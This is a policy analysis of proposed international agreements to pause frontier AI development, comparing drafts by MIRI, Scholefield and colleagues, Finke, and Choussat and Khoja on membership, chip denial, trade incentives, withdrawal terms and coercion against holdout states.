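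*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the main international efforts up to early 2025, including the G7's code of conduct and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and notes that many rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The EU AI Act, by contrast, is binding law and applies to outsiders. Developers can't sell an AI system in the European Union if it breaks the act's rules, wherever they are based. But the act regulates what reaches the European market, and a system can be dangerous before anyone sells it.

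### The two countries the drafts depend on

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which states would have to make sure that development of a model paused if an audit found an unacceptable risk. States would set a threshold for the computing power used in training, and government AI safety institutes would audit any model above it during development. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and it would need both the United States and China.

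Participation alone would achieve little under this design. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so each state would largely be judging its own companies. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, though five Chinese organizations together did similar work. If the danger depends on the least careful developer, a member with a lenient auditor could be as dangerous as a state that never joined.

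The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and each country would have a veto.

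Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a pact between the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. Adding China therefore gives perhaps four times as long, but not the decades they think researchers may need. They expect that the two countries could attract nearly everyone else or suppress the remaining projects. Dean Ball of OpenAI, one of the petition's signers, also thinks the two would be enough to begin with, since other countries would follow.

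Inspectors could enter a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the council agreed unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services to check the other, which the draft allows.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the two countries place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and records of computer use. As the section on arms control described, inspections can reveal too much. Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets are already leaking through departing employees, publications and spies. That is a reasonable answer while the agreement lasts. But if it collapsed, the country that had been behind would keep whatever its inspectors had learned, which would reduce the other's lead.

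| Proposal | Who has to be in | What outsiders face | Terms for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China, then as many others as possible | No AI chips, then sanctions, then force | 12 months' notice, and the leaver gives up its chips |
| Scholefield and colleagues | United States and China | Less trade, fewer shared benefits | None proposed |
| Finke | NATO countries and China (assumed) | Pressure to sign | 4 months' notice |
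| Choussat and Khoja | United States and China | Export controls and sabotage | None proposed |

A coalition of middle powers could try to start an agreement without the United States or China. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea don't lead in AI, but the leaders' chip supply depends on them. If they stopped supplying both leaders, they would slow both at once, so neither would be holding back while the other raced. But the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, and a freeze on new chips would preserve that gap, so China would have good reason to see the embargo as aimed at it. Taiwan and South Korea also depend on American military protection, so they could hardly keep up an embargo that Washington strongly opposed.

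### Denying chips

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members. They would normally approve chip sales to each other, but not sales of chipmaking machines, which would need the consent of both the United States and China because a country might join, build its own chip industry and then leave.

Chip denial suits weakest-link risks best, since it limits how many parties can make a dangerous attempt. It does not make a holdout that already has chips more careful, and a holdout could also use smuggled or rented chips. The draft would still let non-members rent chips in member countries, where inspectors could monitor their use. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this too.

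Better algorithms are harder to keep from a holdout than chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year. If its research kept up that pace, a holdout that couldn't buy chips and lost a fifth of its existing ones every year could still do 2.4 times as much effective training each year as the year before. Research at a fifth of that pace would be enough to offset the loss of chips. But the usual pace depends on research done all over the world, and most of the people doing it would live in member countries that had banned it. In a post defending the draft, MIRI says it thinks a holdout with few chips would need many years of research to overcome the members' advantage.

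A holdout's research could also weaken the rules inside member countries. The draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. With today's methods, 16 chips would take two years to reach the banned level of training. If researchers in a holdout country kept publishing improvements at the usual pace, then after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in under three months, and after four years they could do it in nine days. Members would have to keep lowering the limit until they were inspecting ordinary computers.

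The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, and citizens of member states could not legally fund, teach or supervise banned research anywhere. MIRI worries most about researchers who move, because few people can advance frontier AI and a handful could greatly help a holdout. Enforcing the ban would mean arresting scientists for work that was legal where they did it, which some member governments might refuse to do.

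Denying chips to non-members could hurt countries that pose no danger. The draft defines advanced chips as those made at 28 nanometers or finer, and members would need authorization to sell them to a non-member, even if the chips have nothing to do with AI. Taken literally, that includes the processors in ordinary smartphones. A poor country with no large data centers could lose access to everyday electronics because it hadn't signed. Members could avoid this by automatically approving sales of non-AI chips to countries without significant AI computing power.

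Poor countries may also have practical reasons not to sign. MIRI expects small states to hesitate because monitoring costs are large relative to their economies. The draft would ease that problem by having the governing council's members pay the agreement's regular budget. But those members could also amend the agreement if they agreed among themselves, while other signatories could only recommend changes. A poor country would therefore be accepting future rules written by the United States and China.

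### Closing markets

In 2023 Robert Trager and others proposed an international organization that would certify countries, not companies, for meeting safety standards. As Scholefield and colleagues describe the plan, a country could be certified only if it restricted trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Each new member would therefore make staying out more expensive, as with the Montreal Protocol's trade ban.

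How fast the system spreads depends on whether the restriction applies in both directions. Suppose ten countries have equal markets, and one country's AI companies earn 10 in each of the other nine. Meeting the standards would cost them 30.

| Other countries certified | Earnings if certified, imports blocked only | Earnings if certified, all trade blocked | Earnings if uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|
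| 3 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 4 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 7 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

If certified countries block imports from uncertified ones but keep selling to them, these companies do better with certification once four other countries have it. If certified countries also stop selling, seven others must have it, because a newly certified country loses its customers in uncertified countries. The table doesn't count uncertified countries' loss of foreign AI products, so the two-way ban may still be the stronger threat against a country that depends on imports.

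Restricting market access works well against harms that add up, such as fraud, biased decisions and commercial pressure to race, because each market that closes to careless products prevents some of the harm and reduces careless developers' revenue. It works poorly against loss of control, because a developer can lose control of a system it has never sold. A holdout could also fund itself from its home market or defense budget, or sell goods that nobody can tell were designed with AI.

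Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives, partly because a review of treaties by Hoffman and others found that agreements with enforcement, and those on trade or finance, had worked better than the rest. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because governments may sign trade treaties mostly when they already want what the treaty requires, and a country that has to give up a chance of military dominance is in a different position.

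A fixed cost of meeting the standards would also favor large companies. A company that earned 1 in each country could never recover a cost of 30, even if every country was certified. Trager and others would reduce this problem by requiring licenses only for training that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, so most small developers would pay nothing. A company trying to catch up with the leaders would still have to pay before earning anything.

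### Sharing benefits

MIRI's proposed agreement would also reward members. They could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and wealthier members would give poorer ones technical help and share the cost of monitoring. Such rewards are useful when the weakest link would be careful if it had the means, such as a country without trained inspectors or a company that can't afford good security. Pooled research suits best-shot goods, and under several proposals members would build advanced AI together in one international laboratory.

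A government that hopes to dominate others with AI would have little use for supervised chips. A less ambitious holdout could decline the offer because it can get much of the benefit for free by downloading open-weight models, which are months behind the frontier. Access to the members' AI is therefore worth only as much as the members' lead over those models. If members stopped advancing, that lead would shrink, unless the agreement also stopped open releases. A dishonest state could join for the chips and run a secret project alongside the supervised ones.

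The rewards might also make members more dependent on the leading states. Scholefield and colleagues cite Dennis and others, who suggest that benefit sharing may appeal to leading states because it would increase their share of the world market. If members receive access to American or Chinese clusters instead of their own chips, the clusters' owners can withdraw that access.

Some critics suspect that the leaders want a pause because they are ahead. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public, at a valuation near $1 trillion, only days before it called for a pause. The timing is weak evidence, since a pause would also threaten the growth that such a valuation assumes. The design of the draft agreements is a better reason for suspicion. Scher and colleagues' draft would ban new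 training above its limit but let people keep using models trained before the agreement, 50 to 100 of which already exceeded the limit in mid-2025. A country that hadn't trained such a model before the agreement could not legally train one afterwards. It could download an open one, but the best closed models would stay with the companies that already had them.

### Joining in stages

Scher and colleagues concede that governments aren't ready to sign their draft, so they also describe a version that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures and adds limits later. Joining in stages suits weakest-link problems in which the parties want to cooperate but doubt each other, as in the laboratory groups that did better when they started small and grew. Each early step requires little of the parties, and those that follow through give the others a reason to trust the next step.

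A holdout can exploit a step-by-step process for joining by accepting every step that requires no sacrifice and stalling at the first that does. It would look like a member and receive a member's benefits while continuing its own research. Linking each benefit to a particular step would help. For example, a state that only reported its data centers couldn't use the coalition's chips.

Phasing in an agreement also gives states time to hide chips. Scher and colleagues consider having members declare their largest data centers in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 H100s over the next 30 days, and smaller ones after that. Intelligence services could find the large sites first, but a state that wanted a secret project would have weeks to move chips into small ones. The group's draft instead gives members a single 120-day deadline to declare everything. Steps that are years apart create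 a bigger problem, because a holdout only months behind could catch up before the first real limit applied.

### A right to respond, or to leave

The London naval treaty let members exceed their limits when an outsider's building threatened them. The AI agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues gives members no such right, and its training limit could be raised only if the United States and China both agreed. A right to respond protects members from an outsider's positional advantage, but it is better suited to countering race pressure than to preventing loss of control. If a holdout's system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and a member responds by building one with the same independent risk, the risk to everyone, including that member, rises from 10% to 19%.

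A member that can't respond to a holdout within the agreement has to leave it or try to stop the holdout. Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years, during which a new organization would work out when it was safe to relax the limits. If members couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Members could withdraw on four months' notice, a shorter period than in 72% of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites. He includes a right to withdraw mainly because a non-member might catch up, and wouldn't recommend it if no outsider could build frontier AI.

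Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of unlimited duration that is hard to leave. A departing state would give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines. After leaving, it would face the same measures as any other outsider.

Suppose a holdout starts a data center that takes four months to build, and a member notices after one month and immediately gives notice that it will withdraw. Under Finke's terms, the member can leave in the fifth month, one month after the data center is finished. Under Scher and colleagues' terms, it can leave in the thirteenth month and no longer has the chips to respond. Their agreement therefore has to stop the holdout, because members can't outpace it. Finke's agreement lets members defend themselves, but it also lets a member that merely wants to race leave quickly and take its chips with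 it.

An agreement without a withdrawal clause would not necessarily be harder to leave. International law allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties didn't foresee, and Finke thinks a non-member nearing the AI frontier could count as such a change. But a state might struggle to argue this when the parties had discussed holdouts throughout the negotiations. It would then have to stay in and be overtaken, or break the treaty.

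If an agreement has a fixed end date, companies that expect it to lapse could spend its last year buying chips and preparing training runs, and then all start training at once. Finke notes that members might have to extend the restrictions to these preparations, which would be harder to enforce than a limit on training.

### Disabling a rival's project

Scher and colleagues would let any member of their proposed agreement act alone against a state or group that seemed to be building superintelligence, whether inside or outside the agreement. The member would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. After that it could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or use military force to destroy them. It would have to publish its reasons, limit the harm to civilians and stop once the threat was gone. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

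Choussat and Khoja rely on a similar threat if the United States or China refuses the inspections they propose. Either country could use export controls against the other, sabotage its chip suppliers, corrupt its training data or damage its chips with a cyberattack. They call this deterrence and argue that it could slow AI even without an agreement. Sabotaging suppliers would also hurt companies around the world that depend on the same few factories, and the attacker would lose access to new chips too.

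Coercion is meant for weakest-link risks with a free driver, where one party could endanger everyone and neither payments nor lost trade would change its mind. A holdout could evade it by spreading its chips over many sites, putting them underground, or hurrying to finish before anyone acted. An attack would damage only the facilities the attackers had found, and the holdout would keep its researchers and any copies of its models.

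The main objection to attacking a holdout is the risk of escalation, since only members have promised not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 2025 airstrikes on its nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents. Neither country had nuclear weapons, and neither could do comparable damage to the United States. North Korea, which MIRI also mentions, shows the limits of milder pressure, since it built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

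A threat to attack a holdout's AI project is more believable the more dangerous the members think the project is. Suppose that an attack has a 70% chance of ending the project and that a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as a war with the holdout. If the members put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, the attack lowers it by 7 percentage points and is worth making if the chance of war is below 70%. If they put the risk at 1%, the chance of war must be below 7%. A holdout that thinks the members privately accept the lower figure has little reason to stop.

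The power to attack could also be abused. The acting member would decide for itself whether the evidence was credible, and the council would review the attack only afterwards. Since the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Other countries might reasonably fear that a superpower would use the clause to destroy a competitor's data centers. Some might refuse to join for that reason, but the clause also covers non-members, so staying out wouldn't protect them.

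Members could instead take steps in advance to make their own chips easier to disable. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, and moving important data centers to third countries that could seize them if the owner left the agreement. Hosting data centers would let a third country enforce the agreement without invading anyone, which is perhaps the most useful role for a middle power, but it would have to be willing to confront a superpower that left. Neither method works against a state or company that never joined, so members would still need chip controls or force to stop a determined one.
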